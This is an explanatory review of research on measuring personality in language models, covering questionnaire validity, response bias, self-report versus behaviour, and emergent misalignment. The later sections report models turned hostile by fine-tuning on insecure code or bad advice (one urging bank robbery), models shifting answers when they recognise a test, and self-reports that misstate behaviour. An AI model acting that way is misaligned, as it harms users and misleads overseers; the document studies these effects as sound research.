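A personality questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, such as "I worry about things", which respondents usually rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Before psychologists treat the scores as a measure of personality, they check that the items apply to the respondents, that items about the same trait get consistent answers, that the items group into the expected factors, and that the scores predict behaviour.

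Many items fail the first check when the respondent is a language model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, give the examples "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". They also reviewed the evidence on six characteristics that psychologists use to define personality traits, including stability over time and consistency across situations. They concluded that models fully meet none of the six, though the evidence on some was mixed or thin rather than negative.

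Psychologists usually measure the consistency of answers with Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose answers correlate at r on average, it is approximately

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 3/3.7, or 0.81, which most researchers would accept. Alpha shows that the answers move together but doesn't identify the cause.

Every check except the first needs many respondents who differ from one another. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws one member. Some researchers treat each model as one respondent and compare many models, so their correlations show how models differ from one another. Others give one model many prompts or many characters to play, and correlations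 across characters show how the people the model portrays differ.

### One model, 1,250 respondents

In the best-known favourable study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI. They also gave the models 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Every prompt included one of 50 short biographies, with details such as a love of mushroom ravioli or a job in an animal shelter. The researchers combined these with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer options to create 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They put each item in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

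Instruction-tuned models scored well on reliability. Flan-PaLM 62B's reliability averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while the alphas of PaLM 62B, a base model of the same size, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The researchers then checked whether scores for each trait correlated across the two questionnaires. The table shows the average correlation between the two measures of the same trait, and the average size of the correlation between measures of different traits (calculated from the gap the researchers report).

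| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the larger instruction-tuned models, personality scores also correlated with scores on the other tests much as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness scores went with lower aggression scores, and higher openness scores with higher creativity scores.

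In a second experiment, the researchers tried to set the traits by describing a character with adjectives from a list of 104, adding words such as "a bit" or "extremely" to give nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the questionnaire scores followed the requested levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. In the most capable models, the requested personality also showed in social media posts they wrote.

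This is good evidence that some models can portray people consistently, but much weaker evidence about the models' own personalities, because the biographies supplied much of the variation between respondents. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, whose abstract limits the claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

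The study also does not establish the five factors. Serapio-García and colleagues explored the factor structure only in an appendix, and most of their 104 adjectives came from Goldberg's markers of the Big Five. The right-hand column of the table suggests that the five traits were not well separated, whereas in people they are only weakly correlated.

Sühr and colleagues tested for the factors directly by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 characters, using similarly brief self-descriptions such as "I love to hike". In people, the questionnaire's items group into five clear factors, one for each trait, but none of the models reproduced this pattern. The two studies can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because a model can answer consistently within each trait without keeping the traits distinct, as GPT-3.5's figures in the table show.

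### Agreeing with opposites

Most good questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement means less of the trait. "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed item for neuroticism. Someone who agrees with every item therefore gives contradictory answers. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency by reversing the scores on the reverse-keyed items, then subtracting their average from the average on ordinary items. A program that always strongly agreed would get 4, and the average among about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

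Newer models have the same problem in a more complicated form. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 instruction-tuned models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, with 20,993 people on the same 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. This time each model answered as itself and counted as one respondent. They assume that an answer x is

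x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, and b is a bias towards high or low numbers whatever the item says. The keying k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. Here are four invented respondents on a scale with midpoint 3, ignoring noise.

| Respondent | Trait θ | Bias b | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
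| Anxious person | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

If the questionnaire had only the first item, Model A would look as anxious as the anxious person. With both items, we can recover the trait from half the difference between the answers and the bias from half their sum. We can also test whether a group of respondents differs mainly in the trait or in bias by correlating their scores on ordinary and reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on ordinary items score low on reverse-keyed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

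In people, this correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. In models it was between +0.61 and +0.81. Under the researchers' assumptions, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. This gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the models' correlations stayed positive when those five were excluded.

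These shares describe differences between models, so they depend on how much the models differ in the traits. If developers train every model towards the same profile, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences in their answers. The best models' bias is not far from an ordinary person's. The proprietary models' bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the human level on openness and extraversion. Among open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased.

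Meyer and colleagues also tested the most obvious explanations. The effect remained when they reversed the order of the answer options, showed the model its earlier answers, or read its probabilities instead of its text. Leaving out items with a negation barely changed the result. A general tendency to agree doesn't fit either, because some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

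The bias can also make a poor measurement look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the average correlation between items in the models' answers fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Internal consistency (alpha) was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items but about zero on balanced ones, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The same problem affects behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, if the risky option always has the same label.

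This criticism doesn't explain the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found. The IPIP-NEO has roughly equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, so a constant bias could not have produced alphas above 0.90. The same 300 items give consistent trait scores when one model plays many characters, but mostly measure bias when many models answer as themselves.

### Differences between models

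In the largest comparison of models, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires suit language models, then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so the five-factor structure did not appear. At a correlation of 0.92, two dimensions share about 85% of their variance and can hardly count as separate traits.

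Instruction tuning may explain this, because it shifted scores towards socially desirable traits when base and instruction-tuned versions were compared. If developers train all models towards the same ideal, and models differ mainly in how far they have moved towards it, scores on the desirable traits will rise together and look like a single dimension. A tendency to agree with items could have a similar effect if most items in the four scales are scored in the same direction.

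*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied less between repeated runs, and the relationship between their Big Five scores and self-regulation was closer to the one seen in people. That last result could reflect humanlike structure or a general preference for desirable answers, which would also link high self-regulation to low neuroticism. With only six pairs, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

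Models may also give more desirable answers when they appear to recognize a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which scores moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the desirable end as models answered more items, with a stronger effect in more capable models. The analysis by Meyer and colleagues would not detect a shift that all models share, because it measures only how models differ.

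### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and moral dilemmas in which the model could give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between the models' trait scores and their behavior on the tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little effect on how often they gave in.

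Broad traits are a weak test, though, because even in people they rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked 11 models about their intentions for the task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The table gives the models' correlations with the questions and the task in the same conversation and in separate ones.

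| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour in either condition. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better within the same conversation, but partly because they influenced it. The questions covered only one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the one they had just been asked about. In separate conversations, the models still gave similar answers about whether they would give in to a user, but those answers no longer predicted what they did.

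Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive overall link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the link in any of the other nine. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, the link was stable but in the wrong direction. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them (r = −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones). So self-reports can carry some information about a model's behaviour, but a user can't assume they are accurate.

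### Would better items help?

Making the questions relevant to language models doesn't produce the human five-factor structure. Zierahn and colleagues found that items adapted for models could be relevant enough, while the original human items, about things like parties and belongings, were not. But when they gave 244 models the best questionnaire they had found, the five factors still did not appear.

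Contreras dropped the human traits and wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The 240 direct-rating items yielded five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These were highly reliable (alphas of at least 0.93) and nearly identical in the two halves of the data (congruence coefficients of at least 0.957). Both halves came from the same 25 models, so the match mainly shows that the models answer consistently. But most items also stayed on the same factor when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn. None of the factors matched a Big Five trait.

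To compare the self-reports with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three other language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The two sets of ratings agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51 across models. Self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that is not clearly above zero. The result for guardedness is more informative because people's ratings were most reliable for this trait, yet their correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

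The other 60 items described scenarios and asked the model to choose between four responses. The scenarios and the direct ratings were meant to measure the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated ways (r = −0.067 on average), so at least one format must measure those tendencies poorly. Contreras notes that scenarios narrowed the gap between self-report and behaviour in earlier research but did not close it. Items written for models can solve the problem of relevance and produce very consistent answers, but so far they have not made self-reports a good guide to behaviour.

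### Knowing a structure and having one

Suppose a model plays 100 characters and rates each one's kindness and generosity. If it makes the kind characters generous and the cruel ones stingy, the two ratings will correlate strongly. Now suppose the same model rates itself 100 times and gives about 4.6 for kindness and 4.5 for generosity each time, with a little random variation. The correlation will be close to zero, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Because the self-ratings vary only at random, they can't show how the model thinks traits go together the way the characters' ratings can.

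A model can apply the human trait structure to people without having a stable profile of its own. The structure consists of correlations across many respondents, so no single respondent can have it. A population of models could have it if the models differed from one another along the same five dimensions as people. The results from Meyer and Zierahn and their colleagues are evidence that today's models don't differ in this way. These results don't count against the finding that one model's internal trait directions line up with people's impressions of fictional characters, because that finding concerns how the model represents characters.

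Much of the human structure reappears when models answer as specific real people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real individuals and had them answer a Big Five questionnaire as those individuals. They then grouped the items by how strongly the answers were connected. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five expected groups whether it had a lot of information about each person or very little. Other models recovered the groups fully in some conditions and partly in most of the rest. In a second dataset, though, even the human answers did not divide cleanly into five groups.

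*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) trained two models to answer according to given trait levels, then tested them on the 60 items of the BFI-2, which were not in the training data. Congruence with human factors averaged about 0.81 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama, a little below the 0.85 that researchers usually consider fair. The match was best for openness (0.85 in Qwen) and worst for neuroticism (0.74).

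Even a model that recovers the right five groups doesn't answer quite as people do. A questionnaire is measurement invariant when its items relate to the underlying traits in the same way in two populations. Without this, the same score can mean different things in each. None of Zhang and Ma's comparisons between models and people passed the test of equal loadings, which checks whether each item is as strongly related to its trait in both. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the models' were often stronger.

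## Does changing one trait change the traits that go with it in people?

Training a model on one narrow bad habit can change much of the rest of its behaviour, often in ways people would expect of someone with that habit. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes express hostility towards people when a user asks about something else. Openly requesting the insecure code during training largely prevents this, which suggests that the effect depends on what the code implies about its writer. Results for the Big Five are weaker, because raising one trait moves the others but only some of these changes match how the traits correlate in people.

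### Why this is a stronger test than geometry

Two trait directions can be similar even if the model uses neither of them. Steering only partly shows whether the model links the traits, because some spillover is arithmetic. If the directions for kindness and generosity have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving an activation 10 units along the first also moves it 6 units along the second. By contrast, suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of kind replies in which nobody gives anything away. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way makes those replies more probable, and nothing in the replies requires the model to become more generous. If the model becomes more generous anyway, kindness and generosity probably share something that it uses to produce its answers.

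The correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness across people doesn't tell us what would happen to one if somebody changed the other. Tall people tend to have big feet, but an operation that lengthens someone's legs doesn't change their feet. Yet anyone who hears that a stranger is tall will guess that the stranger has big feet, and a model that has learned from text which traits go together may likewise infer one trait from another. Humanlike spillover from one trait to others would then show that the model has learned people's expectations about traits, but not that its traits have the same causes as a person's.

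### From insecure code to hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several finished models, training them a little further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on either of two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes.

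The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

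The researchers had obtained these wrong answers by instructing GPT-4o to be wrong, so the answers might have carried traces of malice from that instruction into the fine-tuned model. To check this, Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. The model had no written answers to copy and received only a score, which was higher when its answers were wrong. Misalignment still emerged, and the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

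Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report how often four open models gave misaligned answers. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful answers in one of three fields, then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

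| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Control models trained on good answers in the same fields gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, or one answer in 240. The effect is therefore real and large, but even the worst of the models trained on bad answers gave misaligned answers only about a third of the time.

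Such generalisation also occurs with traits that are neither good nor bad. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. After this training, the model gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for most of the 1880s. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but someone who used the archaic ones would probably have lived in the nineteenth century.

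### From an act to a character

Marks and colleagues explain both results in the same way. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and predict that training will make the assistant more like that character. (This is part of their more general theory that post-training selects and refines a character the model learned in pretraining.)

Under Bayes' rule, once we see the assistant do something, the probability that it is a given character is proportional to that character's starting probability multiplied by the chance that such a character would do it. In this invented example, the assistant could be one of three characters, and in the training data it inserts a security flaw nobody asked for.

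| Character | Starting probability | Chance of inserting the flaw | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 1% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Careless coder | 8% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Saboteur | 2% | 50% | 17% | 20% |

For the saboteur, the product after one example is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The three products add up to 0.059, so the saboteur's share is 17%. A saboteur would also want to harm people in other ways, so the model should now give more hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

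Now suppose the user explicitly asks for insecure code, and all three characters would provide it 95% of the time. The same code is then no evidence of which character wrote it. Multiplying every starting probability by 95% leaves their shares unchanged, so the saboteur stays at 2%.

The 17% to 35% rates of misalignment that Vetter and colleagues found are no evidence for this account, because adjusting the example's invented chances can produce almost any rate. With the chances given, more training examples leave the saboteur's probability at about 20%, because the careless coder is just as likely to insert flaws. But if the saboteur inserted flaws 55% of the time instead of 50%, a hundred examples would raise its probability above 99.9%. Marks and colleagues present the account as a useful mental model, and it does not describe how training changes the weights.

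### Requesting the bad behaviour

The prediction about requests is easier to test. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) included an instruction asking for the unwanted trait in the training examples, then removed it when they tested the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in both Spanish and capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but often still used capitals.

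They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment on all three, while the models still learned the narrow habit. A more specific instruction, which stated that the model's code often has subtle errors, also worked. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. So the instruction has to describe the behaviour, not merely make the training prompts look different from the test prompts.

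This fits the inference from act to character, but Tan and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't require that inference. Training changes a model more when the model gave the answer a low probability. The penalty for an answer at 1% is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, whereas the penalty at 95% is only 0.05. An instruction that makes the bad answer probable therefore leaves little for training to change. This mechanism explains the Spanish example well, and that example seems unrelated to moral character.

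Two other results don't fit neatly with a simple explanation based on character. One of the three datasets contained no harmful answers, only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes caused none. This would have been hard to predict, though one can imagine a contrary character who likes bad music and says shocking things. In the second result, models inoculated against the effects of insecure code could still give broadly misaligned answers when a test prompt included "You write insecure code". Tan and colleagues call this mysterious. It suggests that the inoculation instruction makes the link between bad code and malice harder to trigger but doesn't remove it.

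### Characters inside the model

If training selects a character, researchers should be able to find that character in the activations. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature. They trained theirs on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features, and then followed these steps:

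1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.
3. They read the passages of ordinary text that activated those ten most strongly.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the tests found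 no misaligned answers.

The change was easy to reverse. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on a similar amount of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. This suggests that the original fine-tuning had mostly made an existing character more active, because a deep change to the model would probably take more than 120 examples to undo.

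Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models. The most effective single feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, more than any of their fine-tuning did. But only about a fifth of the features they had picked as promising produced any misalignment, and the size of a feature's increase didn't predict how much it produced. Features they chose at random from those that had increased had almost no effect. Many of the features that shift during fine-tuning are therefore side effects rather than causes of the misalignment.

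They also searched a million web pages for text that activated the important features, and found many stories about villains and domination. This seems to support the idea that models learn these characters from human writing. However, fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Either the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing could explain the difference.

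Results from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, point towards the format as a cause. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site, which caused broad misalignment. The lowest-rated answers caused more of it than the highest-rated ones, as an inference about character would predict. But the highest-rated answers caused some too, and it is unclear what bad character a good chemistry answer could imply. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on harmless human text also made it slightly misaligned and slightly incoherent. Some of the measured misalignment may just be damage from further training.

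### Is it just the easiest change to learn?

Zhang and colleagues describe a rival explanation from Anna Soligo and colleagues, which is that being bad in general is easier to learn than being bad in one field. To give harmful advice only about money, a model must recognise questions about money and treat them differently from other questions. Moving every answer along one direction from good to bad gives the same result on the training data without requiring that distinction. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

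Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different course of training could lead a model to a narrow solution, in which it learns the trained behavior with little effect on its behavior elsewhere. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how much the weights change at each step. No run fitted the advice equally well while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere. However, they used only one dataset and varied the training in only one way. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models learned their narrow habits with much less general misalignment, so narrower solutions exist, and adding a single sentence can lead to them.

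Zhang and colleagues also suspect that "persona" is a high-level description of a correlation, not a mechanism. A model that seems to have taken on a toxic character may only be giving higher probabilities to the words such characters use. Fine-tuning may also make a model forget its safety training, but this can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

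The two main accounts are partly compatible. A direction from good to bad may be easy to learn because the pretraining text contains so many characters who are bad in several ways at once. The accounts differ most over whether one direction is enough, and the evidence favours several. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The archaic bird names don't fit a direction from good to bad, although an easy change towards "old-fashioned" could explain them.

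### Raising and lowering the Big Five

Emergent misalignment shows that traits can change together, but "misaligned" is a broad label and psychologists have no human correlations for it. The Big Five allow a more exact test. One tool for it is the persona vector, a term Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait. They used these vectors to monitor and control traits, including by intervening on activations during training to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait.

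Combining persona vectors shows that traits cannot be controlled independently. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered open models with 171 pairs of traits and scored how strongly each pair appeared on a scale from 0 to 200. Pairs that the models already showed without steering averaged 172, while pairs that needed steering averaged 71. A model's default character therefore limits what steering can add. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that subtracting one trait while adding another worked well for opposed traits but had little effect when the two were closely aligned. This is what we would expect if traits are linked, but the cosine similarity between their vectors would alone predict much the same result.

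*Persona Cartography* (2026) changed the weights instead of the activations. For each of the Big Five, the researchers trained one adapter to raise the trait and one to lower it. An adapter is a small set of changes ΔW that they add to a model's weights W. They can scale two adapters and combine them by simple addition:

W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

The scale sets the strength of each adapter, and a negative scale reverses its effect. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each trait mostly rose or fell steadily with the scale, and the effects of combined adapters were approximately additive. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B one adapter that lowered conscientiousness and another that raised extraversion, both traits ended up close to where each adapter alone had put them. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

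Every adapter changed its own trait the most, but also changed at least one other, even though the researchers' training instructions told the model to keep the other four constant. These unintended changes may therefore reflect links between traits that are hard to break, but their size doesn't show how strong those links would be without such instructions. The changes could also come from the separate model that wrote the training examples, if that model associated the traits with each other.

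The researchers also trained a control adapter to leave all five traits unchanged, but it still altered behaviour. With it, Llama apologised almost as often for mistakes it had not made as it did with the adapter for high agreeableness. A fair measure of leakage would have to subtract such effects of the training procedure.

### Comparing the leakage with people

*Persona Cartography* did not test whether the leakage matches human trait correlations. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steered the Big Five traits one at a time but left the effects on the other traits to future research. Two other studies, one using training and the other steering, have compared models with people.

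In the older study, *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 models on 100,000 dialogues showing high or low levels of each trait. They then gave the models questionnaires and compared the correlations between the five traits with those in 619,000 people. The distance between the two sets of correlations (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 1.55 after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.06 after a method that trains on preferred and rejected replies, and 2.10 when they only told the model which trait to have. Neuroticism matched people worst.

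Training may give more humanlike correlations than prompting, as Li and colleagues conclude, but the match is not close. A table for five traits has 20 entries off the diagonal, so a distance of 1.55 means a typical correlation is off by 1.55 / √20, or about 0.35. Setting all of these correlations to zero would give a closer match if human correlations are typically smaller than 0.35, which is likely because the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. Some of the likeness could also have come from the training data. The researchers generated the dialogues with models trained on Facebook posts by real people with known trait scores, and the posts of conscientious people also reflect whatever other traits those people tend to have.

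Blas, Jia and Ferrara (*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, 2026) made the most direct comparison. They steered 13 instruction-tuned models up and down on each Big Five trait at ten strengths, and scored all five traits in the models' answers to questions about everyday situations. They then looked for four links between traits, predicted from human data on Stability and Plasticity, the two broad factors above the Big Five. They counted a link only if the correlations had the predicted sign in all four tests (steering each of the two traits up and down).

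| Link expected from people | Models that showed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| More agreeable, more conscientious | 10 |
| More neurotic, less agreeable | 9 |
| More extraverted, more open | 4 |
| More neurotic, less conscientious | 1 |

Altogether, 24 of the 52 cases (46%) matched, and no model showed all four links. Blas and colleagues think this may show a gap between what models learn and human psychology. But their rule was strict. If the four signs were independent coin flips, a link would pass one time in 16, or in about one of the 13 models. The signs are probably not independent, so the chance level is higher, but matches in ten and nine models still look like more than luck. The link between neuroticism and low conscientiousness is the clear failure, and this conflicts with the earlier result from *PERSONA*, in which steering a model towards "nervous" made it more careless.

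The method has two weaknesses. First, the correlations measure how steadily two traits moved together as steering increased, but not how far the second one moved, so a tiny but regular change can count as a strong link. Second, the program that scored the answers had learned each trait from the same artificial statements the researchers used to find the steering directions. If statements by "neurotic" speakers happened to sound disagreeable, both the steering and the scoring would reflect that association.

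A more conclusive experiment, which none of these studies has run, would train current models on one trait at a time, without instructions to hold the others constant, and subtract the changes in a control model. It could then compare the direction and size of every remaining change with human data on how traits correlate across people and on which traits people expect to find together.

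## Does the structure belong to the model, the text or the test?

A study can find human structure in a language model without the model being humanlike. The structure may already be in the words of the test, or the researchers may have put it there through their choice of labels. Systems far simpler than today's models reproduce a good part of how people describe objects and one another, and psychologists have long suspected that people's own ratings partly reflect the meanings of words. But a model can still use a structure it learned from text. The best evidence that a model does so comes from experiments that change its activations or training.

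| How a humanlike result could arise without a humanlike model | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The words already contain the structure | Run the same analysis on the text without the model |
| The researchers supplied human categories | Analyse the data without labels, or test whether rival categories fit as well |
| The probe learned the task itself | Train the same probe on random labels, or on the model's input |
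| The measure of similarity is too lenient | Score a deliberately crude arrangement with the same measure |

### Human scales in simple word vectors

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, used GloVe, a set of static word vectors with 300 numbers per word. (The final version of the study appeared in 2022.) The overall similarity of two such vectors can't express that dolphins and alligators are alike in size but very different in how dangerous they are. The researchers therefore built a separate scale for each property. For size, an animal's score is

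score = v · (average of "large", "big", "huge" − average of "small", "little", "tiny")

where v is the animal's word vector. Researchers now find trait directions in activations with nearly the same arithmetic.

People rated the same items with sliders, and Grand and colleagues compared the two sets of scores for 52 pairs of a category and a property. The median correlation was 0.47. The correlation was highest for the gender of first names (0.94) and slightly negative for how expensive cities are (−0.15). The median fell to 0.18 when the researchers used only the words for "more" of a property, and to 0 when they used only the words for "less".

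So even a system that can't process a sentence orders many things roughly as people do. Large models seem to do better, since Xu and colleagues obtained a median of 0.82 from Llama 3 70B on 52 such pairs, but only the improvement over word vectors is evidence of anything special to a large model. The method also depends on human labels, because the researchers chose the words at the ends of each scale and showed the same words to the raters. Their result shows that the vectors contain information about size, but it doesn't show that size is one of the main ways the vectors are organised.

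### Personality in a model that fills in blanks

If languages develop words for the most important differences between people, a model trained on text might contain the structure of personality without anyone having to rate people. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tested this with DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. For each of 435 trait adjectives, they gave it a sentence beginning "Those close to me say I have a", followed by two blanks, the adjective and the word "personality". They averaged the model's vectors at the two blanks to get a list of 1,024 numbers per adjective, then correlated the lists for every pair of adjectives. For comparison, they had self-ratings from 507 people and 392 peer ratings on the same adjectives.

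The first three unrotated components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with the human ones. They resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, though only the first exceeded the usual threshold of 0.85. Neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate components in DeBERTa or in any of the 17 other models the researchers tried.

Cutler and Condon think this weakens the case for counting those two among the most basic traits, since the last two of the five components are also the least clear in the human ratings. But the models may have missed something. Neuroticism is largely about what people feel, and other research has found that models mention inner states less often than people do when explaining what a concept involves.

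This is better evidence than the study by Suh and colleagues, in which five preset traits led to five components. The adjectives came from a list chosen for familiarity, and the researchers extracted the components without specifying which adjective belonged to which trait. The first three components also appeared with 1,710 adjectives, with 17,913, and with seven of eight different sentences. The choice of model mattered more, and one trained on health records did poorly.

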